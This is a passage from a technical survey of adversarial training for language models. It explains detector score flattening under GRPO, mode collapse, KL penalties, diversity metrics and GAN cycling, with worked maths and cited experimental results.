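Current methods usually compute each update from the rewards for a group of responses, as GRPO does, so the update depends on how the detector's scores differ within the group. Detector training has a different goal. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this mismatch in the adversarial method of *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. In that method, a student model writes several responses to a prompt, and the detector learns to score the teacher's response above all of them.

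Let t be the detector's score for the teacher's response and r₁, …, r_N its scores for the student's N responses. The detector's loss for this prompt is

L = (1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(rᵢ − t))

Each term is small when the student's response scores well below the teacher's. Cui and colleagues proved that, for a fixed t and average student score μ, L is lowest when all the student's responses score the same.

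The proof is short. Write φ(r) = log(1 + e^(r − t)). Its first derivative is σ(r − t), and its second derivative is σ(r − t) · (1 − σ(r − t)), which is always positive. So φ is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average:

(1/N) Σ φ(rᵢ) ≥ φ(μ) = log(1 + e^(μ − t))

For a strictly convex function, the two sides are equal only if every rᵢ equals μ.

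Take a teacher score of 2 and two student responses with an average score of 0:

| Student scores | Loss on each response | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.127 and 0.127 | 0.127 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.049 and 0.313 | 0.181 |
| −2 and 2 | 0.018 and 0.693 | 0.356 |

The first derivative shows how the flattening happens. If the worse response scores −1 and the better one scores 1, the derivative is 0.047 for the worse response and 0.269 for the better one, so a detector update pushes the better response's score down nearly six times as strongly.

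Cui and colleagues note that the groups need not collapse, because t and μ also change during training. Another reason isn't visible in a single prompt group. If the student sometimes writes what the teacher would write, the same kind of text appears on both sides of the comparison, and the loss rewards the detector for scoring it highly. Ma and colleagues' result that the optimal score is the logarithm of the density ratio plus a constant reflects this. In the example with texts A and B, the optimal scores differ by log 16, or about 2.8, so they are far from equal. The pull towards equal scores is unopposed only when the student's responses have little in common with the teacher's, which is also when the detector can separate them most easily.

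Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not solve the problem, because when the scores in a group are nearly equal, it enlarges their errors along with the real differences. If each score can be wrong by up to η, the detector's ranking is guaranteed to be correct only when the smallest gap between two scores exceeds 2η. The updates therefore keep their size but point in unreliable directions, whereas older GANs stalled because their updates became tiny.

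Cui and colleagues measured how often responses to the same prompt received similar scores while a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student learned from GPT-5-Chat. The run had 1,500 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. They divided the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt's eight responses by that of all scores at the same step. This ratio was below 0.15 for about 8.5% of prompts in the early, middle and late parts of the run, and below 0.25 for about 15%. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama student, doubling the number of responses per prompt reduced the share below 0.15 only from 8.0% to 6.8%, and doubling the number of prompts reduced it only to 7.9%.

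### Widening the groups again

The repair has two parts. The first adds a penalty to the detector's loss, equal to 0.01 times the mean squared difference between a group's sorted scores and a set of targets. The targets are evenly spaced quantiles of a normal distribution with the group's mean and a standard deviation of 1. For four responses, they lie 0.32 and 1.15 above and below the mean. A group with nearly equal scores is far from its targets, so the penalty increases its loss.

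The small penalty weight of 0.01 has more effect when the detector separates the texts well. With two responses, the targets are 0.67 on either side of the mean. If the teacher's score is 2 points above that mean, the combined loss is lowest when the responses score only about 0.11 on either side. If the teacher's score is 6 points above, that distance grows to about 0.60, because the original loss is almost flat there and even a weak penalty can determine how the scores spread out.

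The second part transforms the scores before GRPO computes advantages from them as usual. It standardises the scores within each group, then raises the absolute value of each to the power 1.5 and keeps its sign. Four evenly spaced scores normally have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The transformation changes these to −1.39, −0.27, 0.27 and 1.39, which widens the gap between the best response and the second best.

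With both parts in place, no more than 1.9% of groups fell below the 0.15 threshold at any stage of the Qwen run. All of those groups consisted of eight identical responses, which have to score the same. The extra computation increased training time by about 0.1%.

The table compares the results with those of the unrepaired adversarial method. In the first three rows, another language model marked each answer alongside a reference answer. The score is the student's mark as a percentage of the two marks combined, so 50 means the marks are equal. The win rate counts only answers marked higher than the reference. The last three rows use fixed rules to check the answers.

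| Test | Student | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat score, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen2.5-3B | 48.44 | 50.19 |
| Win rate, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen2.5-3B | 25.1% | 45.3% |
| Chat score, LMSYS-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B | 42.57 | 44.68 |
| Instruction following, IFEval (strict) | Qwen2.5-3B | 68.4% | 71.0% |
| Mathematics, Math500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.0% | 49.6% |
| Mathematics, Minerva Math | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.1% | 17.7% |

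The jump in the win rate looks much larger than the change in the score, probably because a slightly higher mark can turn a tie into a win. On Math500, the unrepaired method made the student worse than it was before distillation (46.4%), while the repaired method improved it. Ten human annotators, each judging the same 50 prompts, also preferred the repaired model's answers.

These results are good evidence that the repair helps, but weaker evidence that flat groups were the main obstacle. The penalty is the part of the repair aimed at flat groups, yet after one adversarial pass over the data, the penalty alone lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's chat score from 48.44 to 47.52, while the power transformation alone raised it to 48.88. The penalty did help when combined with the transformation. It also helped on its own after a second pass, with a score of 49.60 against 48.52 for the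 unrepaired method.

The penalty also forces scores apart whether or not the responses differ in quality. Cui and colleagues showed that the ranking became more stable. With 10% noise, the top response kept its place in 91% of groups instead of 80%. A stable ranking can still be wrong, so the benchmark gains are better evidence that the ranking carried useful information. Their repeated evaluations used the same student answers and varied only the judge's random seed, so they do not show how much the results would change between training runs.

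### Turing-test rewards

A judge that cannot easily separate the texts can also produce a flat or unreliable reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that simulates AI agents' environments. Given an agent's command or click, it generates the terminal output or web page that would follow. Its developers tried a "Turing-test reward", in which a judge model decided whether the output could plausibly have come from a real environment, but training barely converged.

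The developers blame too many false negatives, meaning good outputs that the judge rejected. When the simulated output was identical or nearly identical to the real one, the judge had no sound basis for either answer, so its choice added noise. The developers also tried asking the judge whether the current model's output or the initial model's was closer to the real output. Training converged slowly with this method because the yes-or-no reward was sparse and the judge's preference was unstable when both outputs were plausible. Training converged stably with a reward that graded several qualities separately, combined with a rule-based check.

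A yes-or-no reward wastes many groups even with a perfect judge. If each response has a 5% chance of passing, a group of eight contains no passing response 66% of the time and so produces no update.

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) reports a Turing-test reward that worked. A small Qwen2.5 student answered questions in four domains, and DeepSeek V4 Flash estimated the probability that it had written each answer. The reward was the logarithm of this probability. Two answers with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10 would both fail a yes-or-no test, but their logarithms differ by 1.6, which is enough for GRPO to reinforce the second over the first. The student's accuracy on unseen questions rose by 12.4 percentage points in common-sense reasoning, 13.0 in mathematics, 5.4 in programming and 11.9 in writing database queries. Neither the student nor the judge was given the correct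 answers during training.

False negatives were common here too: in common-sense reasoning, the judge recognised only 34.7% of its own answers. The student still improved, so false negatives alone don't explain the failure in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. The graded reward probably explains part of the difference, as does the gap between the two sources. The small student was much weaker than its teacher, so the judge had real differences to detect, whereas the simulator's problems arose when its output was almost right. The judge also stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a graded score would still work in adversarial co-training.

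### Telling a stall from a strong detector

Three measurements can reveal a stall, and each can also have a harmless cause.

| Symptom | What to measure | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Detector accuracy near 1 | Share of unseen texts or pairs that the detector classifies correctly | The scores still rank the generated texts usefully |
| Little spread within groups | Standard deviation of each group's scores, relative to that of all scores | The responses are identical or equally good |
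| Flat generator curve | Average detector score and quality on an independent test, over training steps | The detector improves as fast as the generator, or the generator has finished learning |

High accuracy is the easiest of these to misread, because it depends only on how the scores of generated texts compare with those of reference texts. Suppose one detector scores the reference text 10 and four generated texts 1, 2, 3 and 4, while another scores the reference text 10 and all four generated texts 2.5. Both have perfect accuracy. The first detector gives GRPO a clear ranking of the generated texts, but the second gives them identical scores, which produce no update. The pairwise loss doesn't show the problem either, since it is about 0.0010 for the first detector and 0.0006 for the second.

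In Arjovsky and Bottou's tests, the detector's accuracy reached 1 against both poor and good image generators, so it was a poor measure of how much the generator still had to improve. Before training, the judge in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* accepted its own answers much more often than the student's, yet the student learned to raise its reward in all 12 runs.

A generator can improve steadily while its average detector score stays flat, because the detector also keeps changing during adversarial co-training. Performance on an independent test can distinguish this from a stall. If that performance is also flat, and the texts in most groups get nearly equal scores despite their differences, the detector is probably no longer giving the generator a useful signal.

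## Mode collapse: causes, symptoms and measurement

A detector scores each text on how convincing it is and does not measure variety across texts, so training a generator on these scores can cause mode collapse even when they rank the generated texts well.

### The best response to a fixed detector

Suppose the detector stays fixed and gives text i the score R_i. The generator's average score is

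J = Σ q_i R_i

Moving a small amount of probability d from text 1 to text 2 changes the average score J by d(R₂ − R₁). Because J is linear in the probabilities, this change is the same however much probability has already moved. The generator therefore maximizes J by putting all its probability on the top-scoring text.

If a detector gives three texts scores of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.51, a generator that writes each text a third of the time has an average score of 0.51. Dropping the first and third texts raises the average only to 0.52. If the scores are accurate, the generator should write the second text only about 8% more often relative to the first, because scores of 0.50 and 0.52 correspond to density ratios of 1.00 and 1.08.

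The argument still holds if the reward is log D or D/(1 − D), because the average of any per-text score is linear in the generator's probabilities. A detector that scores one text at a time also gives the thousandth copy of a text the same score as the first.

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, describe every generator update in standard GAN training as a partial collapse towards a single point, and *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (2017) describes it the same way. The detector's next update limits the collapse by lowering the score of any text the generator overproduces. If that update comes too late, the generator can move its probability to some other text, and collapse turns into cycling.

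Metz and colleagues introduced unrolling, which simulates several detector updates in advance and includes their effect in the generator's gradient, so that the generator's update accounts for the detector's reaction. They tested it on images of three digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. With a detector a quarter of the generator's size, a standard GAN produced about 31 combinations, and a GAN with ten simulated updates produced about 327. With a detector half the generator's size, the numbers were 628 and 817. Doubling the detector's size helped more than unrolling did, so a weak detector was probably a large part of the problem. Unrolling needs derivatives that run from the detector's updates back to the generator, so it doesn't apply directly to sampled tokens.

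### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty gives the generator a reason to keep its other texts. The quantity to maximise becomes

Σ q_i R_i − β Σ q_i log(q_i/π_i)

Here π_i is the probability of text i under the fixed reference model, and β is the weight on the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability between any two texts must leave the total unchanged. This means that R_i − β log(q_i/π_i) has the same value for every text, which gives

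q_i = π_i e^(R_i/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. With a reference model that gives the three texts equal probability, the best shares are:

| KL weight β | Text 1 (score 0.50) | Text 2 (score 0.52) | Text 3 (score 0.51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 0.001 | 0.000000002 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output keeps a probability above zero. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so a weak penalty leaves effectively one solution. The bottom row of the table is consistent with both, since Text 1 keeps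 a probability above zero but the generator would write it about twice in a billion samples. In practice, the penalty preserves variety only if β is not much smaller than the differences between the scores.

GRPO makes that condition harder to meet. If these three texts form a reward group, dividing by their standard deviation of 0.0082 turns the scores into advantages of −1.22, 1.22 and 0. This makes the differences about 122 times as large, so for this update a β of 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, restrains the generator only as much as a β of 0.0003 would with the raw scores.

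The penalty also preserves any imbalance in the reference model. If two texts have the same score and the reference model produces one nine times as often as the other, so does the optimal generator, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore add a bonus to good texts that the reference model rarely produces. With β = 0.1, the rarer text would need a bonus of 0.1 × log 9 = 0.22 to become as common as the other. They report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. But with a detector, equal frequencies aren't always the goal, since one of the two texts may be more common in the reference text.

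### How policy gradients and noise add to the narrowing

The formula describes the optimum, but the route that training takes can narrow the output further. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a generator that has one adjustable number z_i for each text and sets q_i = e^(z_i)/Σ e^(z_j). Following the exact gradient of the average score changes these numbers at the rate

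dz_i/dt = q_i (R_i − J)

The factor q_i gives common texts larger updates. Suppose three texts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0.52, 0.52 and 0.50. The average score is 0.516, so the rates are 0.0020, 0.0012 and −0.0032. The first text gains on the second although their scores are equal.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, even among equally good outcomes, which is too strong as a general claim. If all texts have the same score, their probabilities do not drift. A KL penalty adds its own term to the update, and at the optimum it keeps the probabilities of equally good texts in the same ratio as in the reference model. A language model also has no separate parameter for each text, since its weights affect many texts at once.

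Noise matters because its effects are hard to reverse. A text with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of groups of eight samples, so its score can't affect those updates. If a few unlucky updates make the text rarer, it appears in fewer groups, and there are fewer chances for a good score to raise its probability again.

In one of Sinha and colleagues' experiments, a program trained with GRPO moved through a grid to one of two end points with equal rewards. Thirty-five paths led to one end point and seven to the other. The program reached both early in training but later went almost entirely to the one with more paths, despite a bonus for randomness.

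They also trained a language model on reasoning problems with many valid answers. After GRPO, its samples covered 16% of the valid answers in causal inference, 32% in 3D reconstruction and 10% in Boolean logic. Dividing each answer's reward by that answer's share of the group raised coverage to 44%, 90% and 61%.

This correction depends on answers repeating exactly, which rarely happens with free text. If all eight responses in a group are different, the correction multiplies every reward by eight, and GRPO cancels that factor when it divides by the standard deviation. An experimenter who wanted to use the correction against a text detector would first have to decide which responses count as the same.

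### What collapse looks like

In total collapse, the generator produces little except repeated words, which anyone who reads a few samples will notice. Guan and colleagues attribute a version of this to REINFORCE, in which the generator gets high scores with short repeated fragments.

In partial collapse, the generator keeps a few sentence patterns or topics and loses the rest. This is harder to notice because each text can look good by itself. Metz and colleagues observe that people rating sample quality don't notice missing modes when there are more modes than samples shown. Losing modes can even improve the ratings, because the remaining modes are the most typical and get more of the model's capacity.

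Variety can also disappear within a single prompt. A chatbot may answer different questions differently but give the same answer every time it is asked the same question. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes how, in training on problems with checkable answers, lost variety often appears as a rise in success on a single attempt and a fall in the chance of at least one success in several attempts.

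Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time. After training, it always solves the first but solves the second only 10% of the time, because it has settled on a wrong approach. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 50% to 55%, but its average chance of at least one success in eight attempts falls from 99.6% to 78%.

Model collapse, despite the similar name, is a separate problem that occurs when models train on text that earlier models generated, especially over several generations of models. Rare words and constructions tend to disappear first, and keeping the original human text in the training data can prevent much of the damage. Model collapse doesn't require a detector or reward. Mode collapse in a GAN can happen within one training run, while the reference text stays the same.

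### DANCin SEQ2SEQ

*DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (Wong, 2017) reported total collapse under every training regimen. The generator was trained to rewrite spam emails so that a spam filter would classify them as legitimate, without changing their meaning. The filter was a Naive Bayes classifier, which adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order. It classified 96.0% of held-out emails correctly and, unlike the detector in a GAN, stayed fixed while the generator trained.

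The generator began as a copy of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. A second, frozen copy compared the meaning of the original and the rewritten email. The reward was

reward = λ · P(legitimate) + (1 − λ) · similarity

Wong tried values of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 for λ. Wong trained with REINFORCE, using a running average of past rewards as the baseline. The data were 1,717 spam messages, each cut or padded to 30 tokens, in batches of ten.

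Some early rewrites kept the gist of the message and raised the filter's estimate that it was legitimate, though generally not enough to change the classification. Later output degraded. A lottery notice became "winning winning!!! our teens health health promotions", and other messages became meaningless strings of business vocabulary that scored very well with the filter, such as "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda". Eventually the generator produced only repetitive tokens with little meaning.

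The collapse took one to four passes over the data, or about 170 to 690 updates. A preliminary search over learning rates and other settings did not prevent it. Neither did training only on the 171 messages the filter was least sure about, although the rewrites before the collapse seemed better.

The filter never changed, so this result cannot be explained by two models adapting to each other. The strings of business words are roughly what the best-response argument predicts. When a score adds up one weight per word, even the ideal response is the word with the largest weight repeated in every position. The similarity term did little to prevent this when λ was high.

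The final collapse is harder to explain, since the repeated tokens did not necessarily score well. Wong suggests that sparse rewards may be the cause, because a generator that reaches a low-scoring region gets repeated negative feedback with no information about how to improve. Wong judged the outputs by reading samples and did not measure their variety, so the experiment is a clear example of collapse but provides little information about how it developed.

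### Measuring variety

Partial collapse calls for numbers. The usual measures are:

| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | Average BLEU score of each generated text against the other generated texts; lower means more varied | The same idea in different words; whether the texts make sense |
| Distinct n-grams | Number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of such sequences | The same things as Self-BLEU; the ratio also falls as the sample grows |
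| Reverse perplexity | Perplexity on reference text of a new language model trained on generated text; lower is better | Whether a bad result comes from lost variety or from poor writing |
| Embedding distances, such as MAUVE | Difference between the generated and reference texts after a language model has turned both into vectors | Anything the vectors do not represent |

Measuring diversity by the share of word sequences that are distinct can give nonsense a higher score than real sentences. The texts "the cat sat", "the cat sat" and "the dog ran" contain six two-word sequences, of which four are distinct, so they score 0.67. The shuffled texts "sat dog the", "ran the cat" and "cat ran dog" contain six distinct sequences and score 1.0, the maximum.

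Self-BLEU and distinct n-grams use only the generated text, so their values mean little without a comparison to real text. Guan and colleagues' generators of hospital records all had a Self-BLEU above 0.9. Such records are naturally repetitive, so this isn't a sign of collapse unless real records score much lower.

Reverse perplexity measures how well a new model, trained on the generator's output, predicts reference text. If the generator never writes about a topic, the new model learns nothing about it and assigns low probability to reference texts on it. A related measure that takes less computation is the generator's own average loss on reference text. It requires access to the generator's probabilities, and a few texts to which the generator assigns almost no probability can dominate the average.

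MAUVE groups the vectors into clusters and compares how often texts from each source fall into each cluster. Unlike word counts, it can detect similarity between texts that are worded differently. But a generator that produced only one text per cluster, each at the right frequency, could still score well.

To detect a loss of variety among responses to the same prompt, an experimenter has to generate several responses and compare them. All of these measures depend on the sampling temperature, so a comparison at only one temperature can mislead.

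### How quality can rise while diversity falls

Suppose the reference source produces four texts, each 25% of the time. A generator initially writes each text 20% of the time and nonsense the rest of the time. Adversarial training then removes most of the nonsense but concentrates the output on text A.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of texts A, B, C and D | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.95, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
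| Probability of nonsense | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Share of output that matches a reference text | 80% | 98% |
| Chance that two samples are the same reference text | 16% | 90% |
| Average loss on reference text | 1.61 | 3.47 |

A reader who rates one sample at a time would prefer the second generator. The loss more than doubles because three of the four reference texts now have a probability of only 1%.

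In *Meta-CoTGAN*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2020) found this pattern with SeqGAN on a dataset of news sentences. They measured quality by the BLEU score of generated sentences against real ones, and variety by the generator's loss on real sentences. BLEU-5 counts matching sequences of up to five words.

| Model | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Loss on real text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 0.126 | 2.382 |
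| SeqGAN | 0.138 | 2.773 |
| RankGAN | 0.101 | 3.345 |
| LeakGAN | 0.272 | 2.356 |
| RelGAN | 0.319 | 2.482 |
| Meta-CoTGAN | 0.358 | 2.299 |

SeqGAN also beat likelihood training on the BLEU scores for shorter sequences. RelGAN, a later GAN that uses the Gumbel-softmax method, had much better quality than likelihood training but a slightly higher loss. This trade-off did not appear in RankGAN, which was worse than likelihood training on both quality and loss, or in LeakGAN, which was better on both.

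A rising reward doesn't guarantee quality either. Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, fine-tuned an image generator that creates each picture in four steps. The reward rose, but the variety of the pictures and an independent rating of how well they matched their prompts fell substantially. Freezing the generator and training only the source of its random input preserved more of both.

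### Likelihood training as a remedy

Likelihood training on reference text directly counteracts mode collapse, because the loss −log q(x) grows without limit as q(x), the generator's probability for a reference text x, approaches zero.

In the example with three scores, suppose the three texts are equally common in the reference text and the generator maximises its average score plus 0.001 times its average log-probability on that reference text. The best shares are then 0.016, 0.951 and 0.032. The first text appears about once in 60 samples, compared with about twice in a billion under a KL penalty with the same weight. The second text still dominates, so preserving real variety takes a larger weight.

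Guan and colleagues took one likelihood step after every REINFORCE step and found that this reduced mode collapse. Their main model had a Self-BLEU of 0.918, compared with 0.927 for both SeqGAN and likelihood training alone. The difference is small, and their model also differed from SeqGAN in how it scaled rewards. They did not test the likelihood steps separately, so these results are weak evidence that the steps reduce mode collapse.

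Meta-CoTGAN is a more elaborate version of the same idea. It adds a second language model to RelGAN and trains it by likelihood on equal amounts of real and generated text. An extra loss penalizes the generator for departing from this model's predictions on real text. Before each generator update, the method takes a trial adversarial step, computes the extra loss at the resulting weights and adds its gradient to the actual update. This is meant to keep the generator covering the real text after the adversarial step.

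On a dataset of image captions, Meta-CoTGAN raised BLEU-5 from RelGAN's 0.331 to 0.363 and lowered the loss on real text from 0.756 to 0.578. When Yin and colleagues froze the second language model, BLEU-5 was 0.315 and the loss was 0.580. With the extra loss but without the trial step, they were 0.338 and 0.587. Nearly all the gain in variety therefore seems to come from the extra loss on real text, while the other parts mainly improve quality.

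Yin and colleagues claim only that their method, Meta-CoTGAN, slows mode collapse. RelGAN's loss on real text climbed quickly, and by about 400 epochs its output was too repetitive to be useful. Meta-CoTGAN's loss rose much more slowly. But this loss, which they use to measure variety, is close to what the method's extra loss term trains the generator to improve, so an independent measure such as Self-BLEU would have been stronger evidence.

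### Anchoring the game with a fixed language model

*ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) generates extra training examples for classifiers that recognise toxic comments. It has a small recurrent generator for each category of toxic comment and one shared detector based on BERT, a pretrained language model. It also uses neutral comments written in the style of the dataset by a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, whose weights stay fixed.

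Generator training switches between two objectives every epoch. One reduces a generated text's similarity to the closest neutral comment, and the other raises the detector's estimate that the text is a real example of its category. Li and colleagues call the neutral comments "semantic ballast" and include them to prevent both mode collapse and drift towards neutral language. They alternate the objectives because the two losses differ in scale and change at different rates, which makes a fixed weighting hard to choose.

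They replaced half of the training data in four datasets with generated examples and measured how well a classifier then recognised toxic comments. The table shows the average F1 score, which combines the share of toxic comments found with the share of comments labelled toxic that are toxic.

| Training method | F1 with BERT classifier | F1 with RoBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No neutral comments from the language model | 44.3 | 47.0 |
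| Neutral comments, but no step that reduces similarity to them | 45.7 | 47.8 |
| Full ToxiGAN | 46.7 | 48.4 |

The generator's loss was also smoother with the full method. These results show that the neutral comments are useful, but not that they prevent mode collapse. Li and colleagues did not measure variety directly, and the classifiers may have improved because the generated examples were more clearly toxic.

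The best-response argument also applies to the similarity objective. Average similarity to a fixed set of comments is linear in the generator's probabilities, so the generator could minimise it by repeating the single text least similar to them on average. Alternating with the detector's objective may prevent this, because the best text for one objective is probably not the best for the other. Measuring variety within each category, with and without the neutral comments, would test that explanation.

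## Cycling and forgetting when both models keep changing

Wong's generator collapsed against a spam filter that never changed. When the generator and detector are both learning, they can also fail to settle, even though each update improves the model it changes.

### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to a game with two numbers, θ and ψ, called the Dirac-GAN. The real data all equal 0. The generator always outputs θ, and the detector gives any number x the score ψx. In their notation a high score marks a sample as generated, so the detector tries to raise the output's score, ψθ, and the generator tries to lower it. At equilibrium θ and ψ are both 0, so the generator's output matches the data and the detector gives everything the same score.

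In the simplest version of the game, the objective is just ψθ. Its derivative is ψ with respect to θ, and θ with respect to ψ. If both models take a step of size h at the same time, the updates are

new θ = θ − hψ

new ψ = ψ + hθ

The distance from equilibrium is √(θ² + ψ²). Squaring the two new values and adding them gives

(θ − hψ)² + (ψ + hθ)² = (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²)

because the terms −2hθψ and +2hθψ cancel. With h = 0.1, every step multiplies the distance by √1.01, or about 1.005. After 100 steps the distance has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64.

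| Step | Generator's output θ | Detector's slope ψ | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | 1.17 |
| 47 | −0.04 | −1.26 | 1.26 |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 | 1.37 |

The generator reaches the target at about step 16, but by then the detector's slope is near its steepest, so the next updates make the generator overshoot. The slope starts to fall only once the generator is on the other side. The real data cannot correct the slope, because a data point at 0 gets a score of 0 whatever ψ is.

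Smaller steps slow the growth but don't reverse it. With h = 0.01, a lap takes about 628 steps instead of 63, and the distance grows by 3% per lap instead of 37%.

Alternating the updates, as GANs usually do, stops the two models spiralling outwards in the Dirac-GAN, but they still circle the equilibrium. From the same starting point with h = 0.1, their distance from equilibrium stays between 0.98 and 1.03 indefinitely. Mescheder and colleagues showed that the models don't steadily approach equilibrium however many steps the detector takes per generator step. With more than 400 detector steps per generator step, they spiral outwards at this step size.

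The example is a worst case in one respect, because all the real data sit at a single point. *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* proved that under certain conditions, including overlap between real and generated data, training converges if it starts close enough to equilibrium and takes small steps. Language models are in principle closer to meeting these conditions, although long generated texts and reference texts can overlap very little. Mescheder and colleagues point out that when image data lie close to a thin surface, the pull toward equilibrium is very weak compared with the rotation around it. Long texts probably behave similarly.

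### Turning the spiral inward

One remedy is to penalise the detector for having a steep slope. In the Dirac-GAN, a penalty of weight γ changes the detector's update to

new ψ = ψ + h(θ − γψ)

With h = 0.1 and γ = 1, the distance falls below 1% of its starting value within 100 steps. The penalty must outweigh the outward growth, so here γ must be larger than h. Mescheder and colleagues proved that such penalties also make more general GANs converge near equilibrium if the learning rates are small enough. Adding noise to the data also makes the Dirac-GAN converge, but switching to the Wasserstein distance does so only if the detector trains fully before each generator update.

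In experiments on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, training image generators without the penalty quickly led to mode collapse, while training with it was stable. The penalty acts on the detector's derivatives with respect to pixels, but the detector has no derivatives with respect to tokens. An experimenter could penalise derivatives with respect to word vectors instead, but the proof doesn't cover this.

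Another remedy, common in image GANs, is to keep a running average of the generator's weights and use the averaged model at the end. In the Dirac-GAN with alternating steps of 0.1, an average that gives the newest weight a 1% share at each step follows an orbit about a tenth as wide as the generator's. The average still never converges, because it has no effect on training.

In *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*, Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026) penalise the generator during training when its output differs from the averaged model's output for the same random input. The average lags behind the generator, so the penalty acts like friction and turns the circle into an inward spiral. They proved that any positive penalty weight has this effect, but only for a linearised Dirac-GAN with infinitely small steps.

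All the experiments used images. On a dataset of faces, the method improved FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images, from 3.90 to 3.15 for one generator but worsened it slightly for another, from 2.17 to 2.27. The images a generator made from a fixed random input also changed less from one checkpoint to the next, as one would expect if the method reduces cycling.

For language models, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* combines several kinds of damping. Its generator inserts errors into the steps of maths solutions, and its detector learns to mark each step right or wrong. Both models have a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness. They also use optimistic updates, which follow twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the Dirac-GAN, the generator's update becomes

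new θ = θ − h(2ψ − previous ψ)

and the detector's changes in the same way. Each model in effect responds to where the other is heading. With h = 0.1, the distance shrinks to about 0.61 of its starting value in 100 steps, instead of growing by a factor of 1.64.

The paper used its detector to guide another language model through maths problems. Average accuracy was 85.2% with the full method, 80.9% without the randomness bonus, 79.2% without optimistic updates and 78.4% without either. Damping therefore seems to have produced a better detector, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the undamped runs cycled.

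The paper's convergence proof is also less general than it looks. It relies on each player's objective being strongly concave in that player's own strategy. This is enough in a zero-sum game, where the players' effects on each other cancel, but this game isn't zero-sum. The regularisation must therefore also outweigh those effects, and the weights of 0.01 in the experiments may be too small. The paper does not claim that its training finds the equilibrium.

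### What a detector forgets

A detector with one weight cannot store anything about earlier generators. Real detectors can, but training on only the newest texts does nothing to preserve that information. Once the generator drops a fault, examples of it disappear from the detector's training data, and the detector can stop recognising the fault without its loss increasing. If the generator later returns to the fault, its texts may score well again. Neural networks often lose old skills in this way when they train on new data, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

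Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, showed both halves of this process in separate experiments. In the first, the real data formed a circle of eight clusters. The generator collapsed onto one cluster, moved on when the detector learned to reject it, and continued round the circle back to the first.

In the second experiment, they saved 70,000 generated images of handwritten digits at each of several points in a GAN's training. They then trained one new detector on the sets in order, without showing it the earlier ones again. Its accuracy on each set dropped steeply after it trained on the next. The experiment exaggerates the forgetting in ordinary GAN training, because the detector trained to convergence on each set. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) also describes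 detectors that misclassify samples from earlier generators.

As a remedy, Liang and colleagues penalised changes to the detector weights that had mattered most for recognising earlier samples. With the eight clusters, this reduced the divergence between generated and real data from 19.55 to 11.90, averaged over ten runs. The results for text were mixed. On image captions, the penalty raised a text GAN's BLEU-5 from 0.379 to 0.400, but it also raised Self-BLEU for sequences of up to four words from 0.317 to 0.388, which means the captions became less varied.

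In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) looked for the same weakness in detectors of machine-written news summaries. A detector trained on ordinary samples from the generator gave them an average probability of 0.23 of being human. It gave 0.31 to samples from the same generator one epoch earlier, and 0.79 to real human summaries. The detector had probably never trained on the earlier samples, so this result is evidence of narrow training more than of forgetting. The same detector's average rose much further, to 0.76, when the generator always picked the most probable word.

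### Replay

Replay addresses forgetting directly by training the detector on older generated texts along with new ones. The older texts' labels remain correct because those texts still came from the generator. However, as Liang and colleagues noted, the experimenter has to store old samples, and the detector sees fewer new ones if the batch stays the same size.

The amount of replay varies widely. Scialom and colleagues used replay for only 1% of the detector's examples, a share they took from research on language models that learn a series of tasks. Replay had almost no effect on BLEU-4, which was 20.55 with it and 20.52 without it on question generation, and 16.86 with it and 16.72 without it on summarization.

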